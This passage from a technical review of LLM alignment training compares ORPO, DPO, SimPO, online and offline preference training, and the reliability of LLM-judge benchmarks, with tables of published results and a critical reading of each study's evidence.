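The odds ratio is much gentler than the probability ratio when the chosen answer is likely, and almost the same when it is unlikely. At some points in training, though, the odds ratio is harsher. With the chosen answer's likelihood at 0.5, it pushes the rejected answer down harder than the probability ratio does until the rejected answer's likelihood falls to 0.25, and more weakly after that.

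The researchers supported their choice with a simulation and an experiment. In the simulation, they drew pairs of likelihoods at random between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio varied more widely than the log probability ratio. The experiment is more convincing, because real pairs are not random draws: the two answers to a prompt tend to have similar likelihoods. They trained a model on UltraFeedback with each ratio and the same settings. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4 (a typical token probability of less than 0.02). With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

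That result shows that the two losses behave differently at the same settings, but not that the odds ratio is necessary. A developer could keep the probability ratio and reduce how far the loss pushes down the rejected answer's probability by multiplying the logarithm of the ratio by a number above 1. With a multiplier of 2 and a probability of 0.5 for the chosen answer, the rejected answer's probability would have to fall only to 0.17 to bring the preference term down to 0.11. Hong and colleagues considered multipliers of 0.2 and 1, and compared only log-probabilities, not the quality of the models' answers.

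### Results on 7-billion-parameter models

The main experiments used UltraFeedback and pretrained versions of Phi-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. AlpacaEval 1.0 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, and the harder AlpacaEval 2.0 compares them with GPT-4's. Zephyr is a series of Mistral models trained with SFT and then DPO. The scores for Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

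| Model | Size (parameters) | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT | 2.7 billion | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 2.7 billion | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 2.7 billion | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 7 billion | 71.3% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 13 billion | 81.1% | 7.70% |
| Llama 2, ORPO | 7 billion | 81.3% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β | 7 billion | 90.6% | 10.99% |
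| Mistral, ORPO | 7 billion | 87.9% | 11.33% |
| Mistral, ORPO with cleaned data | 7 billion | 91.4% | 12.20% |

The Llama 2 result is the most impressive, since the model trained with ORPO on one public dataset beat Meta's own chat model of nearly twice its size. The lead over Zephyr β is much less secure, because each of those scores has a standard error of about one percentage point and a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The best ORPO model was also trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The one trained on the original version led Zephyr β by only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and trailed it on AlpacaEval 1.0.

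On MT Bench, the two Mistral models scored 7.23 and 7.32 out of ten, although their training data contained no conversations with follow-up questions. They were weaker at mathematics and coding, which the researchers attribute to the training data.

Hong and colleagues also trained their own baselines by putting Llama 2 through SFT and DPO, but the outputs of both models "could not be evaluated". They take this as a sign that ORPO learns faster from limited data. A fault in the training run seems more likely, because Zephyr's developers had already used the same sequence of SFT and DPO successfully on a model of the same size.

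The Phi-2 baselines produced usable answers but had less training. SFT ran for one epoch (one pass through the data) and DPO for up to three more. ORPO ran for ten, and the evaluated model was the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Some of ORPO's 21-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 1.0 may come from the longer training. The Mistral experiment has no model trained by SFT alone on the same chosen answers, so it doesn't show how much the preference term contributed to the 12.20%.

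### Results on smaller models

A more controlled comparison used OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows how often ORPO's answer scored higher than the other method's, averaged over three rounds of sampling.

| ORPO compared with | HH, 125M | HH, 350M | HH, 1.3B | UltraFeedback, 125M | UltraFeedback, 350M | UltraFeedback, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.0% | 82.7% | 78.0% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
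| PPO | 66.1% | 79.4% | 65.9% | 71.4% | 85.8% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 41.7% | 49.4% | 70.9% | 48.8% | 50.5% | 57.8% |

ORPO clearly beat SFT at every size. Against DPO, it lost or tied at the two smaller sizes and won at the largest. Hong and colleagues see a trend in favour of ORPO as models grow, but three sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and even the largest model is very small.

All these comparisons rely on scores from a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. It was trained on the same dataset as the models it graded, so it may share their mistakes about what people like, and no human raters checked it. It also puts PPO at a disadvantage, because the PPO models were trained to maximize scores from a different reward model, with 350 million parameters. The researchers suggest that this mismatch helps explain PPO's low scores.

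ORPO may also make a model's answers to the same prompt less varied. The researchers sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar their meanings were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Answers to different prompts were less similar with ORPO (0.52) than with DPO (0.60), which the researchers interpret as a sign that ORPO's answers fit their prompts more closely. They report a similar pattern for Llama 2, but that comparison adds little because its DPO model is apparently the one whose outputs they couldn't evaluate.

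### What ORPO saves

DPO normally runs each pair through both the model in training and the reference model, which takes four forward passes. ORPO uses no reference model, so it takes two. This also saves about 14 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter.

ORPO needs half as many forward passes as DPO but saves only about a quarter of the computation, because both methods also need two backward passes per pair to compute the gradient. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so if a forward pass counts as 1 unit, each pair takes about 8 units with DPO and 6 with ORPO. If a developer computes the reference probabilities once and stores them, as Lambert recommends, most of that difference disappears over several epochs.

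The number of epochs can matter more. By the same count, one epoch of SFT and three of DPO come to about 27 for each pair, while the ten epochs of ORPO used for the smaller models and Phi-2 come to 60. ORPO takes less compute when a short run is enough, as with Mistral, which was trained for one epoch.

Leaving out the SFT stage also gives the developer one less set of training settings to choose, and it doesn't seem to make the model worse. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used ORPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, with and without SFT on the same kind of data beforehand. They tested both versions on news articles. A judge model preferred the summaries from the version without SFT to human-written ones 47.6% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the version with SFT.

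### Choosing λ

Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.1 for Mistral. They also trained Mistral with larger values and tracked the log-probabilities:

| λ | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rose | Did not fall |
| 0.5 | Rose | Fell |
| 1.0 | Fell | Fell further |

At a weight of 0.1, which was used for the paper's best results, the penalty was too weak to make rejected answers less likely. It only made the probability of chosen answers rise a little faster, so the model was probably close to one trained with plain SFT.

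With λ at 1.0, ORPO had the same problem as DPO: both answers became less likely, even though ORPO's loss contains an SFT term. The gradient suggests how this can happen. If the rejected answer has a likelihood of 0.8 and the chosen one 0.5, the downward push is 4.0 and the total upward push is 2.6, so words that the two answers share become less likely. With λ at 0.1, the downward push would be 0.4 and the upward push 1.16, and the shared words would become more likely. The outcome also depends on the model and data. When OPT-350M was trained on the HH dataset with λ at 1.0, the rejected answers became less likely, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as in the pilot study.

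On MT Bench, the Mistral model trained with a λ of 1.0 did better than the one trained with 0.1 on roleplay, the humanities and science, but worse on mathematics, reasoning and extracting information from text. Hong and colleagues suggest that a large λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen answers, which helps with open-ended questions but not with those that have one right answer.

### The learning rate

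The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, can do more damage than λ. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, applied ORPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with about 1,100 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, keeping λ at 1. Before training, the model solved 76.1% of GSM8K problems.

| Learning rate | GSM8K | MATH |
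|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ (as in the original paper) | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.4% | 48.2% |
| 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.9% | 46.8% |

The original learning rate lowered the model's GSM8K score by 30 points. Dokmeci and colleagues attribute this to the precision that mathematics requires. The starting point probably matters too. Hong and colleagues started from pretrained models, which have to change a great deal to become assistants, while an instruction-tuned model has many more abilities that large updates could damage. The new experiment also used a λ ten times as large as the one for Mistral.

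With lower learning rates and better data, ORPO improved results modestly. The best pairs came from a search procedure that explores several partial solutions to each problem. After ORPO training on these pairs, the model solved 79.0% of GSM8K and 50.8% of MATH, compared with 76.7% and 48.8% after SFT on the same data. These figures are for the best of five epochs, chosen by test score, so they are somewhat inflated. Averaged over the epochs, the GSM8K scores were 77.9% for ORPO and 76.6% for SFT.

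Another failure also involved models that had already been instruction-tuned. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on UltraFeedback, updating only a small set of added parameters. ORPO lowered the MT Bench score of Llama 3.2 3B from 6.33 to 2.12 and that of Qwen3 4B from 7.35 to 5.41. SmolLM3 3B barely changed, from 4.84 to 4.70. Llama got worse in every category, from mathematics to creative writing.

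Sinha and colleagues don't identify the cause. The SFT term may have replaced the models' own style with that of worse answers from UltraFeedback, as seems to have happened when Im and colleagues added such a term to DPO. But imitating mediocre answers wouldn't normally bring a model down to 2.12. An unsuitable learning rate is a more plausible explanation, given what happened to Llama on GSM8K.

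### Teaching small models to reason

ORPO has worked better in distillation, where a small student model learns from a larger teacher. In *ORPO-Distill* (Singh, Vaddina and Birru, 2025), the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter InternLM model. For each question, the chosen answers were the teacher's attempts that reached the right result through reasoning, and the rejected answers were the student's attempts that reached a wrong one. The researchers set λ to 1 to suppress wrong reasoning, not just discourage a style.

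The table gives average accuracy on five tests of medicine, science, general reasoning and mathematics. SFT and ORPO used the same teacher solutions for both students, so this comparison tests the preference term better than most of the original experiments did.

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B | InternLM 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 39.1% |
| SFT on the teacher's reasoning | 37.6% | 48.7% |
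| ORPO, mistakes from the untrained student | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| ORPO, new mistakes after every epoch | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| ORPO, a mixture of old and new mistakes | 43.2% | 55.8% |

ORPO with the untrained student's mistakes beat SFT in nine of the ten combinations of student and test. The source of the mistakes mattered, since InternLM's accuracy on the medical test was 40.6% with SFT and 49.3% with ORPO on the student's own mistakes, but only 41.7% when Singh and colleagues used the teacher's wrong answers instead. This makes sense, because penalising errors that the student would rarely make should have little effect.

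Using only the newest mistakes lost more than half of ORPO's advantage over SFT, even though by that reasoning they should have worked best. Singh and colleagues think that as the student improves, its wrong answers become less varied and closer to correct ones, which leaves less to contrast. Mixing in mistakes from the untrained student restored the variety.

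## How these methods compare with reinforcement learning and DPO

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often against weak SFT or RLHF baselines. When other groups later compared several of the loss terms on the same models and data, DPO usually beat RRHF, SLiC-HF and the original form of ORPO. Later experiments suggest that the source of the training answers often matters more than the choice of loss.

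### RRHF, SLiC-HF, ORPO and DPO on the same models

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compared eight existing preference methods with a new one of their own. SimPO uses the loss

L = −log σ( β( p(y⁺) − p(y⁻) ) − γ )

where p is an answer's average log-probability per token and γ is a margin. It scores answers as RRHF does and requires a margin as SLiC-HF does, but it has no SFT term and no reference model.

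They ran every method in four settings. In two of them, they put a pretrained model through SFT on chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the other two, they started from a developer's finished chat model. That model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst. The researchers tuned the settings of each method separately. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

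| Method | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Llama 3 8B, pretrained | Mistral 7B, chat model | Llama 3 8B, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (after SFT) | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 12.1 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

DPO beat RRHF, SLiC-HF and ORPO in all four settings, narrowly on Mistral and by a wide margin on Llama 3. On Arena-Hard, it also beat them in three of the four settings, but on the Mistral chat model it scored 16.3, below ORPO (20.8), SLiC-HF (18.9) and RRHF (18.1).

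SimPO's lead calls for more caution because it is the researchers' own method, but their experiments with parts of it removed are still informative. Removing the margin lowered SimPO's score on pretrained Mistral from 21.5 to 16.8, which is still well above RRHF's 11.6, even though the two methods then score answers in the same way. The remaining differences are the shape of the loss and RRHF's SFT term, so the SFT term may have lowered RRHF's score.

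In the comparison, dropping the reference model also saved a modest amount of time and memory. SimPO, which has no reference model, took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO.

### Splitting ORPO into two stages

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested directly whether merging imitation and preference training is a good idea. They noticed that ORPO's preference term already contains the SFT loss. With P for an answer's length-averaged likelihood, the term expands to

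L_OR = −log P(y⁺) − log( 1 − P(y⁻) ) + log( P(y⁺)(1 − P(y⁻)) + P(y⁻)(1 − P(y⁺)) )

The three parts are the SFT loss on the chosen answer, an unlikelihood penalty on the whole rejected answer, and a correction that makes the result depend only on the ratio of the odds. For the earlier example with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.4, they add up to 0.69 + 0.51 − 0.69 = 0.51. The correction cancels some of the SFT loss's effect, but together the three parts still push the chosen answer up with a strength of 0.80, compared with 1 for the SFT loss alone. A separate SFT term could therefore be redundant.

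The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways. The one-stage runs lasted up to two epochs, while the two-stage runs used one epoch of SFT followed by one of preference training, so the amount of training was similar.

| Starting point | Training loss | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pretrained model | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8 | 8.4 |
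| SFT model | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Adding an SFT stage before ORPO did not improve results as long as ORPO's loss kept its SFT term. Removing the term after that stage raised the win rate by more than ten points, to DPO's level. In this experiment, the two stages therefore worked better separately than merged, although both parts of the loss were useful on their own. A likely reason is that once a model has learned to imitate the chosen answers, further imitation competes with the preference signal. Im and colleagues' results with an SFT term added to DPO are consistent with this.

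The experiment may overstate how much merging hurts performance. For the one-stage loss, the researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1, and the largest worked best, so an even larger value might have narrowed the gap. Both tests also rely on a language model's judgments of the answers, so they would miss gains in general knowledge and reasoning, which Im and colleagues found for two of their three models.

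SFT doesn't need much data when it is a separate first stage. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score after SFT on 5% to 10% of a dataset of 208,000 conversations.

The paper also cleanly compares unlikelihood with ranking. ASFT drops the correction from ORPO's preference term, leaving imitation plus unlikelihood. After an SFT stage, it scored 16.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with ORPO's 24.1. ORPO did better because it penalizes the rejected answer relative to the chosen one, instead of penalizing it on its own as ASFT does. Pairwise CRINGE had beaten plain CRINGE for the same reason.

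Gorbatovski and colleagues found this pattern across eight methods, after tuning for each method a factor β that multiplies the scores inside the loss. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the four methods that compare the two answers scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the four that judge each answer separately scored between 13.5 and 17.3. Only one of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into these two groups of four puts all the comparing methods on top, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether a method used odds or DPO's ratio to a reference model made no consistent difference, which suggests that ORPO's effectiveness does not come from the odds ratio.

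The researchers attribute this to some prompts having higher-scoring answers on average than others. A loss that judges answers separately uses some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which doesn't change their order. However, no group of methods clearly won on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers suggest that a model this small can't learn the harder pairs with either kind of loss.

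### Answers from the current model

All these experiments used a fixed set of pairs. In RLHF, the model keeps generating new answers as it learns, which could explain RLHF's advantage better than the reinforcement learning update.

In the earlier unlikelihood example, penalising "Sydney" made "Melbourne" the most likely answer. If the dataset only marks "Sydney" as wrong, training can't correct this. A model that writes its own training answers will soon write "Melbourne", and a judge can then give that answer a low score. Training on a fixed pair can also reverse which answer is more likely but barely change what the model writes, if both answers come from other models and are extremely unlikely under this one.

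In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect by using the same loss for online and offline training. The loss was IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between two answers instead of an ever-larger one. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters and labelled four public datasets. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, the model being trained wrote new pairs throughout training, and a smaller preference model judged them. This preference model was trained on the same labelled data, so online training had no additional information about what the raters liked.

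Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting model. The researchers searched over several settings for the offline runs but used only one for the online runs, so the comparison if anything favoured offline training.

They then tested possible explanations:

- **More varied data.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new model on them offline. This barely improved on ordinary offline training, except on one dataset.
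- **Better answers.** They built pairs from the answers of the final online model, which were much better than the original ones. The offline model still improved only slightly on its starting point.
- **Larger models.** Increasing the model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current version of the model. Offline training also worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Tang and colleagues interpret this as imitating the first steps of online training.

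Better answers did not help IPO, though PRO gained a great deal from ChatGPT's answers. PRO's SFT term may explain the difference, since plain SFT also gained from those answers. IPO trains only on the difference between two answers, so a model may learn little from a pair in which both are excellent. When Tang and colleagues instead ran SFT on the better answer of each pair, offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training. SFT can use good answers from any source, while a purely contrastive loss seems to need answers the model might write itself.

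The offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online models ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. Getting better at ranking answers did not improve the models' writing, so a falling ranking loss on fixed pairs is poor evidence that a model is improving.

### Separating the loss from the data

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied both whether the model writes its own training answers and whether the loss lowers the probability of bad answers. In one artificial task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. DPO on fixed data clearly beat SFT on the chosen answers, and DPO on the model's own new answers beat both, as well as PPO. In a second task, the best length was the average length in the data, about 203 tokens,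 and all the methods performed about equally well.

SFT on good answers can be enough when the model already writes them often. When good answers are rare, lowering the probability of bad ones and sampling new answers both help, and doing both helps more than either alone. Tajwar and colleagues found the same advantage for DPO over SFT on real preference data with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence each method minimises. SFT spreads probability over all the good answers in the data, while reinforcement learning and contrastive losses quickly concentrate it on some of them.

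A newer experiment suggests the relative sizes of the two effects. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. A copy of the model wrote the training answers, and they varied how often that copy received the latest weights. A reward model judged answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked solutions to mathematics problems. They trained separate models for the two kinds of task, so the last column comes from different models than the others.

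| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO on answers from before training | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, weights updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, weights updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Updating the source of the answers during training raised scores by 30 points on AlpacaEval and 5 on MATH500. Changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO lowered those scores by 8 and 0.6 points, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard. The offline run also used the model's own answers, so matching the data to the model at the start of training isn't enough. For mathematics, updating the source every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step, but the 100-step interval made training on user requests unstable.

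Lanchantin and colleagues also added an SFT term to online DPO and saw no benefit. Without it, the chosen answers had not become much less likely, so there was little to correct. The conflicting results with SFT terms may therefore be due in large part to the use of fixed datasets.

Sampling new answers has drawbacks. The developer needs an automatic judge, and the model's output became less varied during online training on mathematics with both losses. Online preference training is also still "constrained by what the learner actually produces", according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). To teach something the model never does, a developer needs examples from elsewhere, and SFT remains the simplest way to use them.

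### When a high score was luck

None of these comparisons includes a method that puts a quality label in the prompt. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analysed a separate weakness of conditioning in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They studied models like Decision Transformer, which condition on total reward, or return. Asking such a model for a high return works only if the high returns in the data came from good decisions.

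One of their examples translates easily into ratings of answers. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are careful and always earn 9 out of 10. The other half are eccentric, earning 10 from one rater in ten and 0 from everyone else. If the developer requests a 10, Bayes' rule gives

p(eccentric | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model always writes the eccentric answer, whose average rating is 1. Using a reward model or DPO would avoid this, because the careful answer is preferred in 90% of direct comparisons. Requesting a rating of 9 also solves the problem here.

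Sometimes even the best request leaves a model short of the approval rate it could reach. Suppose 10% of the training answers are good, and raters approve 90% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones. Approved answers are then half good and half poor, because each kind makes up 9% of all answers. A model that conditions on approval will therefore write good answers half the time and be approved 50% of the time, while a model that always wrote good answers would be approved 90% of the time. Repeated rounds of sampling and training, as in Quark, would help.

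Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let α be the share of attempts in the data that achieved the requested return, ε the chance that a step turns out differently from its usual outcome, and H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the developer subtracts each reward from the target as the model earns it, the average return falls short of the request by at most

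ε (1/α + 2) H²

With one step, an ε of 0.01 and an α of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.12. With ten steps and the same ε and α, the bound is 12, which is more than the highest possible return, so it doesn't limit the shortfall at all. When ε is zero, the model achieves whatever return the developer requests, as long as some attempts in the data achieved it.

Luck is not a concern for Quark's toxicity tokens, because a fixed toxicity classifier always gives the same text the same score. Luck matters more when the labels come from individual people. A scorer that predicts the typical rating removes some of this luck, which may be one reason SteerLM improved when predicted scores replaced human ones. Luck matters most for agents whose results depend on other people or on unreliable software.

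Long tasks cause problems even when outcomes involve no randomness. In one of the paper's examples of this, requesting a moderately high return makes the model more likely to begin with the worse action. To avoid this, the developer has to request a return so high that at most one in ten billion attempts at a 20-step task would reach it. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of individual steps don't need such an attempt in the data, because they can combine good steps from different attempts.

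### Length, judges and small models

Nearly all the comparisons between loss terms use a language model to judge the answers, and its judgments can be a poor guide to overall ability. Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO had a win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, but this is not credible evidence that the 9-billion-parameter model was better overall. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous answers to their own questions, SimPO moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the AlpacaEval win rate suggests.

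A higher score from an LLM judge doesn't rule out losses on other tasks. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on user requests raised Llama's AlpacaEval score, with GPT-4o as the judge, from 32.0 to 62.8, but lowered its MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both user requests and math problems avoided this loss, with 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on MATH500.

Bias toward longer answers is a persistent problem in evaluation. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length, but the version of Arena-Hard that Meng and colleagues used did not. The one method that beat SimPO there, a reference-free relative of DPO with an SFT term, produced answers about 50% longer than SimPO's. Reward models can have the same bias. In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs on user requests, answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher, and the researchers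 had to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

MT Bench has the opposite weakness, since it hardly separates the methods. For the Llama 3 chat model, AlpacaEval scores ranged from 26.0 to 44.7 across the methods, but MT Bench scores, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, were all between 6.7 and 7.0. Meng and colleagues attribute small differences on MT Bench to chance, because it has only 80 questions and grades each answer alone. SteerLM 2.0's 0.2-point lead over DPO on MT Bench is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

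Many of the original papers used weak PPO baselines, and the independent comparisons by Meng and colleagues and by Gorbatovski and colleagues can't replace them because neither included PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues' GRPO runs are better evidence about reinforcement learning, but they used only one starting model. All the models in these comparisons have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the methods' ranking can change with model size.

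### Current training recipes

The RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, describes current practice as three kinds of training. SFT teaches answer format and basic instruction following. Preference tuning, by RLHF or related methods such as DPO, adjusts style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then improves performance on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each stage has its own loss and data, so this practice is closer to Gorbatovski and colleagues' two-stage version of ORPO than to the original.

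Lambert adds that RLHF generalises better than SFT to new kinds of task. Many early papers tried to approximate RLHF with a limited amount of instruction tuning, but Lambert concludes from later work that developers can't easily do without RLHF and related methods. The objection to their cost has also weakened as developers choose to spend more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5% of the model's total compute. The Allen Institute for AI ran the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, released in November 2025, for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

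Developers still use fixed preference data, but they now try to make it resemble the model's own output. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 recipe. Before DPO begins, the model writes a batch of answers, a judge rates them, and the developer mixes them with existing pairs. This avoids running a judge throughout training. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses a similar approach for research agents, whose long searches make online reinforcement learning expensive. After SFT, the model attempts each task several times. Pairing its two best attempts with its two worst gives about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

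Some ideas from the earlier sections are still used within larger training recipes, such as the SFT term Meta added to DPO and Anthropic's inoculation prompts. NVIDIA moved away from SteerLM but kept its ratings for training reward models.

The methods that training software supports are another hint about demand. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) built AlignTune, a toolkit that offers SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and six other methods, most of them variants of GRPO. It doesn't list ORPO, RRHF or SLiC-HF, but one toolkit is weak evidence that developers have abandoned them. The absence of label methods is even weaker evidence, because developers can write a label into the prompt and run ordinary SFT.

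Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish complete training recipes for their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how often these companies use quality labels or extra loss terms, or why they may have rejected them.
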